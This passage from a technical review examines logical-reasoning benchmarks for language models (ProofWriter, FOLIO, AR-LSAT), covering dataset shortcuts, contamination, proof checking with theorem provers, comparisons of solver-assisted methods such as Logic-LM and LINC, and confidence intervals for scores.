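| Label-first | Label-first | 99.9 | 99.0 |
| Label-first | Rule-first | 53.0 | 69.2 |

Each model was nearly perfect on the kind of problem it was trained on and much worse on the other. Zhang and colleagues also set BERT's parameters by hand so that it solved every problem up to depth 10, which shows that the model is large enough for the task. A model trained on a mixture of both kinds still generalized poorly, scoring 95.6% on the mixture at depth 6 but 55.2% on a slightly altered version of the label-first problems.

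They then rebalanced the rule-first data so that True and False were about equally common for any number of rules up to 80, which removed most of the rule-count cue. On the rebalanced problems, the original rule-first model's accuracy at depth 6 fell from 95.5% to 88.3%, which shows that it had been using the cue. A model trained on the rebalanced data scored 68.1% on label-first problems, up from 57.3%. That is still poor, probably because other cues remained.

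Removing several cues at once soon becomes impractical. Among the rule-first problems with 15 facts, 90.8% had the answer True. The share rose to 97.5% among those whose facts and rules also had an average length within a certain narrow range, and to 99.1% among those that also had exactly 58 rules. Only 0.9% of the answers in that last group were False, so making half of them False without shrinking the dataset would require generating about 56 times as many problems and discarding most of them.

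The generator for closed-world ProofWriter produces roughly equal numbers of True and False questions about each theory, so rule count, or any other feature of the theory alone, should be little use for predicting the answer. A useful cue would have to involve the question too, such as the number of rules that could lead to the attribute it asks about or, in the open-world version, the word "not".

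### Do prompted models use the same shortcuts?

These experiments used models trained on hundreds of thousands of problems from one generator. A prompted model typically sees a few worked examples at most, so it has little chance to learn that the answer is more often True for long theories in a particular dataset. The results therefore don't carry over directly to prompted models, but they could apply to a recent model if its developer trained it on similar generated puzzles.

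Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *JustLogic*, provide some evidence about prompted models, partly because their own benchmark turned out to contain a shortcut. Their program combines valid forms of argument and fills them with unrelated general statements. One problem has these premises:

- Either relics are artifacts or dogs are capable of barking.
- If relics are artifacts, then fertilizers contain phosphorus.
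- If dogs are capable of barking, then fertilizers contain phosphorus.

It follows that fertilizers contain phosphorus, whichever half of the first premise is true. The possible answers are True, False and Uncertain, which means Unknown.

The premises always mention the statement in question when the answer is True or False, but not when it is Uncertain. Uncertain statements also tend to have plainer wording. A simple rule that uses these two differences scores 79.6% without any reasoning.

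GPT-4o scored only 65.6% with chain-of-thought, so it can't have been making full use of the shortcut. GPT-5.5 scored 88.8%, so it must have done more than follow the shortcut, though we can't tell how often from its total score. Part of the shortcut is also sound logic, since premises that never mention a statement normally can't prove or disprove it. The benchmark's weakness is that it has no questions about statements that the premises mention but neither prove nor disprove.

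### When the conclusion is common knowledge

World knowledge is a bigger concern for FOLIO because its stories are realistic, so a model can sometimes guess the answer. Han and colleagues screened every story and rewrote the 39.2% that had problems with factual accuracy or bias.

The most direct test is to withhold the premises. Chen and colleagues gave GPT-4 only the question and the possible answers, and told it to rely on what it already knew. Besides FOLIO and ProofWriter, they tested LogiQA 2.0, a set of reasoning questions from the Chinese civil service exam:

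| Benchmark | Accuracy without premises | Chance level |
|---|---|---|
| JustLogic | 33.7% | 33.3% |
| ProofWriter | 37.0% | 33.3% |
| FOLIO | 40.0% | 33.3% |
| LogiQA 2.0 | 52.1% | 25.0% |

ProofWriter's result is unsurprising, since nobody can know from memory whether an invented character called Gary is red. FOLIO has some questions a model can answer from memory, such as one about which country won the most medals at the last summer Olympics. But the 6.7 points above chance may overstate how much memory helps, because always answering True would score 38.5% on FOLIO's official test set. When the prompt no longer told GPT-4 to expect equal numbers of each answer, FOLIO's gap from chance grew to 9.6 points. On either figure, GPT-4 could not have got most of its FOLIO score from memory alone.

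Withholding the premises doesn't rule out that a model reads them but favors an answer that fits its beliefs. Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, tested for this by rewriting FOLIO premises to contradict common sense. To check whether the models had accepted the new premises, they also showed each original premise beside its rewritten version and asked which was true in the story. GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude 1.3 and PaLM 2 all did worse on the rewritten problems.

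The drop doesn't show how much knowledge helped on the original problems, because a model may reason well about neutral material and make errors only when a premise contradicts what it learned in training. Separating the two effects would require a third version of each problem, with the same logic but neutral content such as invented words. If accuracy fell between the realistic and neutral versions, knowledge had been helping. If it fell only between the neutral and false versions, the false premises had been interfering.

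Wu and colleagues also analyzed unaltered FOLIO problems, which avoids any side effects of rewriting. They asked each model whether it believed the premises and the conclusion, then used a regression to see which of these beliefs predicted a correct answer. None of these beliefs should matter for a model that relied only on logic. All four models did better when they believed more of the premises, and when their belief about the conclusion matched the label. Most of the effects were statistically significant, but they are correlations, and realistic stories may also be easier in other ways.

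Han and colleagues attributed about 5% of GPT-4's errors to common sense. That figure can't measure how often common sense led the model to the right label, because the researchers examined only wrong answers.

Background knowledge helps less on AR-LSAT and ParaRules, because a model can determine which committee director C serves on, or whether Alan is nice, only from the problem itself.

### Has the model seen the questions before?

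Public benchmarks can end up in a model's training data, which is known as *contamination*. The model may then reproduce an answer or a worked explanation from that data instead of deriving it.

Searching the training data for benchmark questions is the simplest test, but it requires access. Olausson and colleagues could do it for StarCoder+, an open model with a public search tool for its training data, and they found neither FOLIO nor ProofWriter there. Memorized answers are therefore unlikely to explain why StarCoder+ scored higher on FOLIO with a solver (56.0%) than with chain-of-thought (41.8%). The search did not cover GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, whose training data OpenAI has not published, or AR-LSAT and ParaRules, which the study did not use. A search for matching text can also miss reworded copies.

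Of the four benchmarks, AR-LSAT is the most likely to have appeared in training data, because old exams and explanations of their answers have been online for years. GPT-4 scored only 35.1% on it in 2023, so if it had seen the puzzles, it gained little from them. A score above 95%, however, doesn't rule out that a model benefited from having seen them.

AR-LSAT's answer key has eight wrong answers, most of them probably copying errors, which could provide an easy test of whether these models memorized the dataset. A model that had memorized it would tend to repeat the wrong answers, while one that solved the puzzles would give the correct ones. Kimi K2.5's answers differ from the key on about ten questions, which could include all eight. The test can't detect a model that memorized the exam papers rather than the dataset, and eight questions can reveal only strong memorization.

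Newly generated problems give the best evidence that current models don't depend on memory. In *QMFOL*, for example, Gemini 3.1 Pro had near-perfect accuracy on problems that the researchers had generated themselves, so it could hardly have memorized the answers. GPT-5.5's 88.8% on JustLogic is weaker evidence, because the data was already public when the model came out.

A model that scores well on new problems may still have scored higher on an old benchmark because it had memorized some of it. Checking this requires comparing the model's scores on old and new problems of the same kind. New ProofWriter problems are easy to produce because anyone can run a generator again, but people would have to write new FOLIO stories and logic games. Chen and colleagues point out that regeneration replaces a leaked test set but doesn't help if developers have trained a model on the generator's typical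 patterns.

### Checking the written steps

Another approach is to check the reasoning a model writes down. *Beyond Correctness* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, December 2025) did this for 10,830 answers from ten models. Five were general models, such as GPT-4o and Llama 3.1, and five were reasoning models, including DeepSeek-R1 and o4-mini. The 1,083 problems came from ProofWriter, FOLIO and ProntoQA-OOD, a generated benchmark with invented words such as "gorpus".

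Their system, MATP, works as follows:

1. The tested model writes its reasoning step by step, then answers True or False.
2. GPT-4o translates the premises, the conclusion and every step into first-order logic.
3. The theorem prover Vampire checks whether the premises prove each step, disprove it or do neither.
4. The system collects the proved steps and checks whether they establish the correct answer by themselves.

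This sorts the right answers into four groups:

- **All steps are correct and they prove the answer.**
- **Some steps are wrong, but the others prove the answer.** In one case, GPT-4o added that the dog eats itself, which the premises didn't establish and the proof didn't need.
- **All steps are correct, but they don't prove the answer.** Asked whether Fiona is not big, GPT-3.5 showed that Anne is big.
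- **Some steps are wrong, and the others don't prove the answer.** A small model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 made up information to complete a proof about Sally.

A model can also take correct steps and still give a wrong answer. GPT-4o once derived that Bob is white, as the problem required, and then gave the wrong final answer.

On the simpler problems, general and reasoning models had similar accuracy but differed in the quality of their proofs. More than 96% of DeepSeek-R1's responses on ProntoQA-OOD had a complete proof and only correct steps. Llama 3.1 8B often reached the right answer without a valid proof. Reasoning models also left some proofs incomplete or invalid on ProofWriter, and all the models had more faulty steps on FOLIO. Zheng and colleagues attribute the FOLIO result partly to their own system's trouble with natural language and partly to background knowledge that the stories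 leave out.

### Who checks the checker?

The obvious objection is that GPT-4o can mistranslate a step, so that Vampire checks something the model never wrote. In one FOLIO answer, DeepSeek-R1 wrote that a pet dog is a type of pet, which is true by definition. GPT-4o translated this as

∀x (Dog(x) → Pet(x)),

or "every dog is a pet". The premises didn't prove that, so the system marked a correct step as unsupported.

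Translation was also the main reason the system sometimes gave no verdict. It failed on 1.04% of responses for ProntoQA-OOD, 1.22% for ProofWriter and 31.92% for FOLIO. Zheng and colleagues left these failures out of their analysis, so the FOLIO results describe only the two thirds of responses that the system could process, which probably come from the stories with simpler language.

Retrying a translation when the Vampire theorem prover's result disagrees with the label catches some errors in the premises and conclusion, but it can miss a mistranslated step, such as the one about pet dogs.

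To measure how often the system judged steps correctly, three of the researchers labeled the steps in 600 responses by hand. The scores below are *macro F1*, which combines precision and recall for each of the three verdicts and then averages them. The other two columns show how well GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 did when asked to judge the steps directly, without a theorem prover:

| Benchmark | MATP | GPT-4o as judge | DeepSeek-R1 as judge |
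|---|---|---|---|
| ProntoQA-OOD | 94.3% | 47.8% | 61.3% |
| ProofWriter | 91.2% | 49.4% | 42.4% |
| FOLIO | 84.4% | 45.2% | 37.6% |

The prover clearly helped, but the averages combine very different results for the tested models. The system's scores on DeepSeek-R1's steps were 52.2% for ProofWriter and 61.3% for FOLIO, the lowest for any model on those benchmarks. A few mistakes may account for these low scores, because macro F1 gives a rare verdict the same weight as a common one. If most of those mistakes resembled the one about pet dogs, the study understates how well DeepSeek-R1 reasoned.

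In step 4, the system uses only what the model wrote down, so a model can fail for not restating a premise it relies on, even if its reasoning is sound. This favors models that state everything explicitly, and may account for some of the difference between general and reasoning models.

A valid written proof shows that the answer follows from the premises, but the model may have reached the answer some other way and generated the proof afterwards. The study also excluded questions whose answer is Unknown, because they have no proof to check.

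## Is one reasoning method really better than another?

Many published scores for chain-of-thought and solver-assisted methods are not comparable, because papers use different questions, solvers and numbers of attempts, and treat failures differently. Any of these differences can change a score by several points. Studies that vary one thing at a time give a clearer answer. Solvers help most when a problem is easy to translate into formal logic but takes a lot of search, and they add little accuracy when a model is already nearly perfect without one.

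### How Logic-LM works

Logic-LM is the solver-assisted method that Pan and colleagues introduced in 2023. It has three steps:

1. The model translates the problem into a formal language. The prompt explains the grammar and gives one to five worked examples from the same benchmark.
2. A solver works out the answer: Pyke for ProofWriter, Prover9 for FOLIO and Z3 for AR-LSAT.
3. An interpreter, either a set of fixed rules or a language model, matches the solver's output to one of the answer options.

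In Pyke's language, "Big people are rough" becomes something like `Big($x, True) >>> Rough($x, True)`, where `$x` can be anyone.

A solver can't run a formalization that breaks the rules of the solver's language, so a method needs a *fallback*, another way to answer. Logic-LM's fallback is chain-of-thought. Pan and colleagues also tested *self-refinement*, in which the model uses the solver's error message to correct its formulas, but their main results don't include it. The model answers each question once, at temperature zero.

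### How LINC works

LINC, which Olausson and colleagues introduced the same year, uses Prover9 for everything and takes a vote:

1. The model translates the premises and the conclusion into first-order logic ten times, with enough randomness for the versions to differ.
2. Prover9 processes each version and returns True, False, Unknown or an error.
3. The most common result becomes the answer. If two results tie, the one that came first wins.

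LINC has no fallback, so a final result of "error" counts as a wrong answer. The prompt contains eight worked examples from FOLIO, even for ProofWriter questions.

Olausson and colleagues gave chain-of-thought the same ten-way vote, so both methods had the same number of attempts. On FOLIO, voting helped LINC but not chain-of-thought, probably because single formalizations often fail. About 13% of GPT-4's formalizations had syntax errors. The most common error was using one symbol in two incompatible ways, such as "Summer" as a property of a year in one formula and as a thing that students love in another.

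After voting, 2% of LINC's answers with GPT-4 were still errors. If each attempt had failed independently 13% of the time, voting would have left almost no errors, so the failures must be concentrated in certain problems.

### Two sets of scores that don't match up

These are the GPT-4 results from the two papers, both from 2023:

| | Logic-LM | LINC |
|---|---|---|
| Solver for ProofWriter | Pyke | Prover9 |
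| Attempts per question | 1 | 10, with a vote |
| If the solver can't run | Chain-of-thought answers | Counts as wrong |
| ProofWriter questions | 600 from D5 | 360, equal numbers at each depth from 0 to 5 |
| ProofWriter score | 79.7% | 98.3% |
| Chain-of-thought on the same questions | 68.1% | About 72% |
| FOLIO questions | 204 | 182 |
| FOLIO score | 78.9% | 72.5% |
| Chain-of-thought on the same questions | 70.6% | 75.3% |

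LINC appears to score 19 points higher than Logic-LM on ProofWriter and six points lower on FOLIO. The ProofWriter gap can't be credited to any one factor, because the two evaluations used different solvers, prompts, numbers of attempts and questions.

Even chain-of-thought, the baseline for comparison, has three different GPT-4 scores on FOLIO. It scored 68.9% on the 226 private test questions that Han and colleagues used, 70.6% on the 204 validation questions, and 75.3% on the 182 that remained after Olausson and colleagues removed faulty ones. This 6.4-point spread is nearly as large as Logic-LM's 8.3-point lead over chain-of-thought.

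Han and colleagues ran Logic-LM and LINC with GPT-4 on their 226 questions. Logic-LM scored 78.1% and LINC 73.1%. Both beat chain-of-thought, although LINC had scored below it in the original LINC paper. This comparison is fairer because the questions are the same, but it still compares complete methods, so it can't show whether Logic-LM led because of its formalizations or its fallback.

The AR-LSAT questions may also differ between papers. Pan and colleagues describe their 231 questions as the test set, but the original dataset has 230 test questions and 231 validation questions.

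### How much of the score comes from the fallback?

The *execution rate* is the share of problems whose formalization the solver can run. With a fallback, a method's score has two parts:

overall accuracy = execution rate × accuracy when run + (1 − execution rate) × fallback accuracy

On AR-LSAT, Z3 could run only 32.6% of GPT-4's formalizations, and 60.0% of those gave the right answer. The solver therefore contributed 0.326 × 60.0 = 19.6 percentage points to Logic-LM's score of 43.0%. The other 23.4 points, more than half of the total, came from chain-of-thought.

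A different fallback would have produced a different ranking. If Logic-LM had guessed at random among the five options whenever Z3 couldn't run, it would have scored about 33%, less than chain-of-thought alone. The same calculation for the other benchmarks gives these results, in percent:

| | ProofWriter | FOLIO | AR-LSAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Execution rate | 99.0 | 79.9 | 32.6 |
| Accuracy when run | 79.6 | 80.4 | 60.0 |
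| Logic-LM as published | 79.7 | 78.9 | 43.0 |
| With random guessing as the fallback | 79.1 | 70.9 | 33.0 |
| With no fallback | 78.8 | 64.2 | 19.6 |
| Chain-of-thought alone | 68.1 | 70.6 | 35.1 |

On FOLIO, Logic-LM loses nearly all of its lead over chain-of-thought if it guesses randomly on the problems its solver can't run. With no fallback, it would have scored below LINC's 72.5%, though the two were tested on slightly different sets of questions. On ProofWriter the fallback hardly matters, because the solver could run almost every problem.

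The solver did contribute something on AR-LSAT and FOLIO. If the fallback gave the same answers as the chain-of-thought baseline, Logic-LM's whole lead must come from the questions that the solver ran. On AR-LSAT, the solver ran a third of the questions, so an overall lead of 8 points means a lead of about 24 points on those questions, or 60% against roughly 36%. On FOLIO, the solver was right on about 80% of the questions it ran, and chain-of-thought was right on about 70% of them.

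Pan and colleagues' results support using a solver when GPT-4's formalization runs and chain-of-thought when it doesn't. They don't show that GPT-4 did better by formalizing these problems than by reasoning in words, because for two thirds of the AR-LSAT questions it never produced a formalization that ran.

Self-refinement raised the execution rate but added little to the score. On FOLIO, the published figures imply that it made about 12 more problems runnable and that the solver got about 9 of them right. This is nearly the same rate as chain-of-thought, which had been right on about 30 of the 41 problems that failed to run. On AR-LSAT, refinement made about 17 more problems runnable, and the solver got roughly half of them right, compared with about a third for the chain-of-thought fallback. Error messages can reveal syntax errors such as a missing bracket, but not valid formulas that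 have the wrong meaning.

### A 39.2% gain that is 17 points

Pan and colleagues report that Logic-LM achieves average relative gains of 39.2% over direct answering and 18.4% over chain-of-thought. A rise from 40% to 60%, for example, is a relative gain of 50%, or 20 percentage points.

Both figures are averages over all 15 combinations of three models and five benchmarks, although the paper's text presents the 39.2% as a result for GPT-3.5 alone. This is what the gains look like in percentage points:

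| | Average relative gain | Average gain in points |
|---|---|---|
| Over direct answering, all three models | 39.2% | 16.9 |
| Over chain-of-thought, all three models | 18.4% | 7.3 |
| Over direct answering, GPT-4 only | 25.0% | 13.7 |
| Over chain-of-thought, GPT-4 only | 10.4% | 4.9 |

Relative gains look largest where the starting score is lowest. On AR-LSAT, the ChatGPT model of the time scored 17.3% with chain-of-thought and 26.4% with Logic-LM. The difference is 9 points, or a relative gain of 53%, and the chain-of-thought score was below the 20% expected from guessing.

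The averages also obscure a large loss on PrOntoQA, a set of program-generated problems about invented creatures such as wumpuses. GPT-4 scored 98.8% on it with chain-of-thought and only 83.2% with Logic-LM. Pyke could run every formalization, but about one in six gave the wrong answer.

### Changing only the solver

Lam, Thatikonda and Shareghi (2024), in *A Closer Look at Tool-based Logical Reasoning with LLMs*, tested whether the choice of solver matters by itself. They kept the model and the problems the same, and used the same worked example in every prompt, translated into each solver's language. They allowed no self-refinement and no fallback. These are GPT-4o's results in percent:

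| Solver | ProofWriter: execution rate | ProofWriter: accuracy | FOLIO: execution rate | FOLIO: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pyke | 99.8 | 79.2 | – | – |
| Z3 | 75.0 | 74.2 | 40.0 | 36.0 |
| Prover9 | 97.3 | 95.7 | 84.0 | 66.5 |

The ProofWriter figures are averages over open-world questions from D2, D3 and D5. Pyke has no FOLIO results because it has no built-in way to express "either A or B, but not both".

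Prover9 beat Pyke by 16.5 points on ProofWriter, close to the 18.6-point gap between LINC and Logic-LM. Most of that gap could therefore come from the solver and the language it requires. LINC's ten-way vote was probably not the main reason, because GPT-4o reached 95.7% with a single attempt.

Pyke ran nearly all the problems but got about a fifth of them wrong, as it did in Logic-LM. Its rule chaining should be enough for ProofWriter, whose labels come from the same kind of inference, so the errors probably come from how the problems are translated into Pyke's format.

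Z3 showed the opposite pattern. On FOLIO it could run only 40% of the formalizations, but 90% of those gave the right answer, compared with 79% for Prover9. Suppose each solver had a fallback that was right 70% of the time, about the level of GPT-4 with chain-of-thought. Z3 would then score 36.0 + 0.60 × 70 = 78.0%, and Prover9 would score 66.5 + 0.16 × 70 = 77.7%. The fallback would shrink the gap between the solvers from about 30 points to 0.3, and readers who saw only the final scores would conclude that the choice of solver made no difference.

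The best solver also depends on the model. Gemini 1.0 Pro scored 91.0% on open-world ProofWriter with Z3 and 62.5% with Prover9, whereas GPT-4o scored higher with Prover9. More worked examples didn't always help. GPT-4o with Prover9 scored 66.5% on FOLIO after one example, 58.0% after two and 62.0% after four.

Results can also change when a company updates its model. When Lam and colleagues tried to repeat an earlier ProofWriter experiment with SatLM, a method that uses Z3, the execution rate fell from 99% to 20% because GPT-3.5 kept leaving out a closing bracket. The method had not changed, so comparing another method's new results with SatLM's published ones would also have meant comparing different versions of the model.

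### Changing only the formal language

The notation may matter even when the solver stays the same. Beiser, Penz and Musliu (2025), in *Intermediate Languages Matter*, compared four formal languages on seven models, with eight styles of prompt and no fallback. On PrOntoQA and ProofWriter, average accuracy was as follows:

| Language | Solver | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Pyke's rule language | Pyke | 45.8% |
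| Answer set programming | Clingo | 53.9% |
| First-order logic in the notation of NLTK, a Python library | Prover9 | 60.4% |
| First-order logic in standard notation | Prover9 | 65.3% |

The last two rows use the same logic and solver, and differ only in how the model writes the formulas. The five-point gap between them could be due to chance, but the gap between Pyke and either version of first-order logic is too large for that.

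An earlier version of the study, *Making LLMs Reason?* (Beiser and Penz, 2025), also varied how much supplementary information the prompt included. A formula such as Rains → WetStreet gives the model more information than p1 → p2. Overall accuracy differed by as much as 53.2 points between the best and worst combinations of language and prompt.

The choice of prompt can also determine whether the solver appears to outperform chain-of-thought. In the later study, GPT-4o-mini's best chain-of-thought score was 84.0%. With standard first-order logic, its best score was 100%, but its average was 72.9%. Comparing only the best scores favors the solver-assisted method because it had 16 chances at a high score (eight prompts on each of two benchmarks), while chain-of-thought had two.

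### New methods beside old baselines

Several later methods try to improve the translation step. *LOGICPO* (2025) trains open models to write better formulas, using FOLIO for training and ProofWriter to test whether the skill carries over. Fan, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *SymbolLKG*, have a model turn the problem into a graph of facts, rules and constraints. A *router* then picks Z3, Prover9 or Pyke for each problem, so one benchmark can use several solvers. These are their results in percent:

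| | Chain-of-thought | Logic-LM | SymbolLKG |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProofWriter | 68.1 | 79.7 | 73.6 |
| FOLIO | 70.6 | 78.9 | 71.4 |
| AR-LSAT | 35.1 | 43.0 | 57.9 |

SymbolLKG's reported score on AR-LSAT is 15 points higher than Logic-LM's, but the two scores appear to come from different language models. The paper's baselines match Pan and colleagues' 2023 results for GPT-4 to two decimals on all five logic benchmarks, while SymbolLKG ran on Llama 3.3 70B, a newer model. The lead could come from the model, the method or both. Separating their effects would require scores for Llama 3.3 with chain-of-thought and with Logic-LM.

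*Matrix as Plan* (2026) compares methods more carefully. It tests each method on the same five models, including GPT-4o and Kimi K2, and uses the same prompt for a given method and model throughout. It leaves the FOLIO and AR-LSAT entries blank for Aristotle, a rival method, because Aristotle's public code had no reproducible setup for those benchmarks.

### Solvers against reasoning models

He and Wang (2025), in *When Do Symbolic Solvers Enhance Reasoning in Large Language Models?*, found that the better reasoning method depends on the kind of problem. They tested GPT-4o, which is not a reasoning model, on two logic benchmarks. In ZebraLogic puzzles, the model must work out each house's color, owner and pet, which takes a lot of trial and error. In EntailmentBank, it must build a chain of steps from known facts to a hypothesis, and some of the rules those steps need are unstated.

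| Benchmark | Chain-of-thought | Solver-assisted |
|---|---|---|
| ZebraLogic | 28.2% | 71.7% |
| EntailmentBank | 81.8% | 27.4% |

On ZebraLogic, the model only had to state the constraints, and the solver searched for the solution. Even CodeLlama 13B, a much weaker model, scored 35.2% with a solver, higher than GPT-4o with chain-of-thought. The solver-assisted method could retry up to ten times after a syntax error, but this gave GPT-4o no advantage on these puzzles, since its accuracy was the same with one attempt as with ten.

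On EntailmentBank, the formulas often left out rules that a reader would take for granted. The size of the loss may be exaggerated, because the solver-assisted method was given no worked example there but was given one for its best ZebraLogic result.

By this reasoning, AR-LSAT should benefit from solvers, since its problems also require finding arrangements that satisfy a set of rules. But its searches are small and its wording is harder to translate than ZebraLogic's, which both reduce the solvers' advantage.

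A reasoning model's score can depend heavily on its output limit. Beiser and colleagues first allowed DeepSeek-R1 2,048 tokens per answer, which was enough for the other models. R1 often ran out of tokens, and averaged 21.1% when writing standard first-order logic for the solver. With 20,480 tokens it averaged 85.5%. At that limit, its best score was 99.8% with a solver and 99.0% with chain-of-thought, so the solver had almost no room to improve on chain-of-thought.

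Newer evidence from AR-LSAT points the same way, since Kimi K2.5 did no better with Draft-and-Prune than with chain-of-thought alone.

### Does a solver save money?

A solver can still be worthwhile if it lets a small model do the work of a large one. *Large Language Models Imitate Logical Reasoning, but at what Cost?* (McGinness and Baumgartner, 2025) compared reasoning models with three small open models that only translated problems for Z3 to solve. The comparison used 300 PrOntoQA problems that needed one to three steps and included distractors.

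Their system checks the translation by having Z3 test both the conclusion and its negation. Exactly one of the two should follow in these problems, so if Z3 gives the same result for both, the translation must contain an error, and the small model tries to repair it. The check wouldn't work unchanged on open-world ProofWriter or FOLIO, where the right answer may be Unknown.

The small models with Z3 were more accurate than DeepSeek-R1 and used about 20% of its computation. A model's computation is roughly

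2 × active parameters × tokens,

where the active parameters are those that the model uses for each token, and the tokens include both the prompt and the output. Small models with short outputs save on both factors. Z3 itself added almost nothing, since it needed 1 to 10 milliseconds to solve a problem and a few hundred to start up and load it.

OpenAI's o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were also nearly perfect on these problems without a solver. McGinness and Baumgartner couldn't calculate how much compute either model used, because the companies don't publish the models' sizes. The reduction in compute may also be smaller on FOLIO or AR-LSAT, where small models would make more translation errors and need more attempts. LINC needs additional compute because it generates ten translations per question.

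Cost can also depend on which model does the translating. *Language Models and Logic Programs for Trustworthy Tax Reasoning* (2025) uses a solver to apply tax law to individual cases. Reasoning models were better at solving the cases directly and at writing formulas without examples. But ordinary chat models did surprisingly well at translating the facts of a case when given a few good examples. Choosing those examples carefully lowered the expected cost of a correct tax filing.

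### The case for and against solvers

The best argument for solvers is that they never make an invalid deduction. Olausson and colleagues tested how much this matters by having models write the formulas and then answer without the solver, Prover9. The models did no better on ProofWriter than when they answered directly, whereas adding Prover9 raised GPT-4's score to 98.3%. The gain therefore came from the solver's deduction.

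Solvers also fail on different questions from models that reason in words. These are the results for GPT-4 on the 182 FOLIO questions:

| | Chain-of-thought right | Chain-of-thought wrong |
|---|---|---|
| LINC right | 108 | 24 |
| LINC wrong | 29 | 21 |

The two methods' total scores differ by only five questions, but each method solves some questions that the other misses, which a comparison of averages doesn't show. Choosing the right method for every question would give a combined score of 161 out of 182, or 88%. Using both methods may therefore be more productive than looking for a winner, but it would require a reliable way to choose between them when their answers differ.

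Another advantage is that people can find the exact sentence that went wrong by comparing the formulas with the text. In one of Pan and colleagues' examples, GPT-4 confused "below" with "above" and wrote a constraint that put Dan and Eve in the wrong order.

The same example shows the main weakness of solvers. The formula was syntactically valid, so the solver ran it without warning. People and language models can often recover from a small misreading because the rest of the text makes the meaning clear, but a solver has only the formulas. It also can't supply obvious facts that the text leaves out or handle problems that its formal language can't express.

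Current reasoning models make few deductive errors on problems like those in the four benchmarks, so accuracy is now a weak reason to use a solver. Cost and checkable proofs are still good reasons. Solvers should also remain more accurate on problems that require much larger searches, provided the model can translate them correctly.

### What a fair comparison must report

To show that one method is better than another, researchers should run both on the same version of the same model, with the same questions. Copying a baseline from an older paper is not enough, even if the benchmark has the same name. The report should include:

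- **The questions.** This means the release of the benchmark, the split, the number of questions, and a list of any that the researchers removed or corrected.
- **The prompts.** Readers need to know how many prompts the researchers tried for each method, and the average score as well as the best.
- **The attempts.** Votes, retries and output limits should be equal, or the report should show what happens when they are.
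- **The solver and its language.** If a new method also switches from Pyke to Prover9, the old method needs a test with Prover9 too.
- **The failures.** The execution rate, the accuracy when run and the fallback's accuracy should appear separately, along with the score without any fallback.
- **The paired results.** A two-by-two table like the one above shows how many questions each method alone got right.
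- **The cost.** The total should count every token, including failed translations and discarded votes.

Gains should be reported in percentage points. To credit a gain specifically to the solver, researchers also need to test a version in which the model writes the same formulas but does the deduction itself.

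## Can these benchmarks still tell strong models apart?

These benchmarks can tell strong models apart only to a limited extent. On AR-LSAT, the best published score is one question short of the maximum possible with its faulty answer key, so the benchmark can't rank the strongest models. FOLIO and ProofWriter can still distinguish between smaller and cheaper models, but a gap of a few points between two such models means little. ParaRules doesn't seem to have any recent scores.

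### The latest scores without a solver

The newest scores for FOLIO and ProofWriter are from November 2026. Canoğlu and Qara (2026), in *Prove What You Can*, tested five models on the 182 FOLIO validation questions that Olausson and colleagues had kept, and on 225 open-world ProofWriter questions. The ProofWriter sample has 75 questions for each label and 45 for each depth from 1 to 5. One prompt asked only for the label, and the other asked for a short chain of thought first. These are the results in percent:

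| Model and reasoning setting | FOLIO, label only | FOLIO, chain-of-thought | ProofWriter, label only | ProofWriter, chain-of-thought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash, high | 84.6 | 82.4 | 89.8 | 87.1 |
| GPT-5 Nano, high | 79.1 | 76.4 | 96.4 | 96.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, default | 67.0 | 76.9 | 53.3 | 72.9 |
| Grok 4.3, low | 84.1 | 85.2 | 83.6 | 85.3 |
| Qwen 3.5 Flash, on | 85.2 | 83.5 | 92.9 | 93.8 |

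The prompt made little difference to most scores, probably because a model with reasoning on works through the problem before it answers, whichever prompt it gets. The exception is Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, which gained almost 20 points on ProofWriter when it had to write out its reasoning.

Most of these are small or fast models, not their developers' best. The flagship models of late 2026 don't seem to have published scores on any of the four benchmarks.

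The latest AR-LSAT scores are from March 2026. Ni and colleagues gave three models the 230 test questions, with three worked examples and a chain-of-thought prompt. GLM-4-plus scored 49.1%, DeepSeek-R1 83.0% and Kimi K2.5 95.7%.

The latest ParaRules scores date from 2020 to 2022, when models trained on it reached about 99%. The closest recent result is from *Punctuation and Predicates in Language Models* (2025), which trained three models on RuleTaker, the collection that includes ParaRules. GPT-2 Small and Gemma both reached 96%, and a DeepSeek model reached 93%. GPT-2 dates from 2019, so a high score after this kind of training does not show that a model is strong.

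Small models without such training still have plenty of room to improve. In *Learning to Prove, Not Just to Answer* (2026), Qwen2.5-7B averaged 49.7% on FOLIO and 48.7% on ProofWriter. Reinforcement learning on a different set of logic problems raised these scores to 62.8% and 67.3%.

Some recent papers still use GPT-4's 2023 scores as baselines, as Fan and colleagues did. On AR-LSAT, Kimi K2.5 scored 60 points higher than that baseline.

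### How much of a gap could be luck?

A benchmark is a sample of the questions its makers could have asked, and another sample would give a somewhat different score. If a model gets a share *p* of *n* independent questions right, the 95% interval around its score is roughly

± 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*).

The first three rows below use typical sample sizes and scores from older studies, and the last three use recent results:

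| Questions | Accuracy | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 204 from FOLIO | 75% | ±5.9 points |
| 231 from AR-LSAT | 40% | ±6.3 points |
| 600 from ProofWriter | 80% | ±3.2 points |
| 182 from FOLIO (Grok 4.3) | 85.2% | ±5.2 points |
| 225 from ProofWriter (GPT-5 Nano) | 96.0% | ±2.6 points |
| 230 from AR-LSAT (Kimi K2.5) | 95.7% | ±2.6 points |

Halving the width of an interval takes four times as many questions. The formula is less accurate for scores near 100%, where the interval should extend further below the score than above it. A better method gives Kimi K2.5 an interval of about 92% to 98%.

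The perfect LSAT score that Ku reported for Kimi K2 Thinking illustrates sampling error. The same model scored 97.2% on 1,037 questions from ten earlier exams. At that accuracy, a model has about a one in nine chance of a perfect score on a 77-question exam. Ku tested several models of about this strength, so it isn't surprising that one of them got a perfect score.

The intervals in the table are too narrow when questions share a passage or theory. If each passage has *m* questions, and *r* is the correlation between a model's results on two questions about the same passage, the interval grows by a factor of about

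√(1 + (*m* − 1)*r*).

AR-LSAT has nearly six questions per passage, so if *r* were 0.2, its interval of ±6.3 points would widen to about ±8.8. FOLIO has about three questions per story, so with the same *r* its interval would widen from ±5.9 to about ±6.9. The 0.2 is only an illustration, and researchers could estimate the real value from their own results. The problem is smaller for ProofWriter if the sample is random, since 600 questions drawn from about 1,000 theories would rarely include more than two about the same theory.

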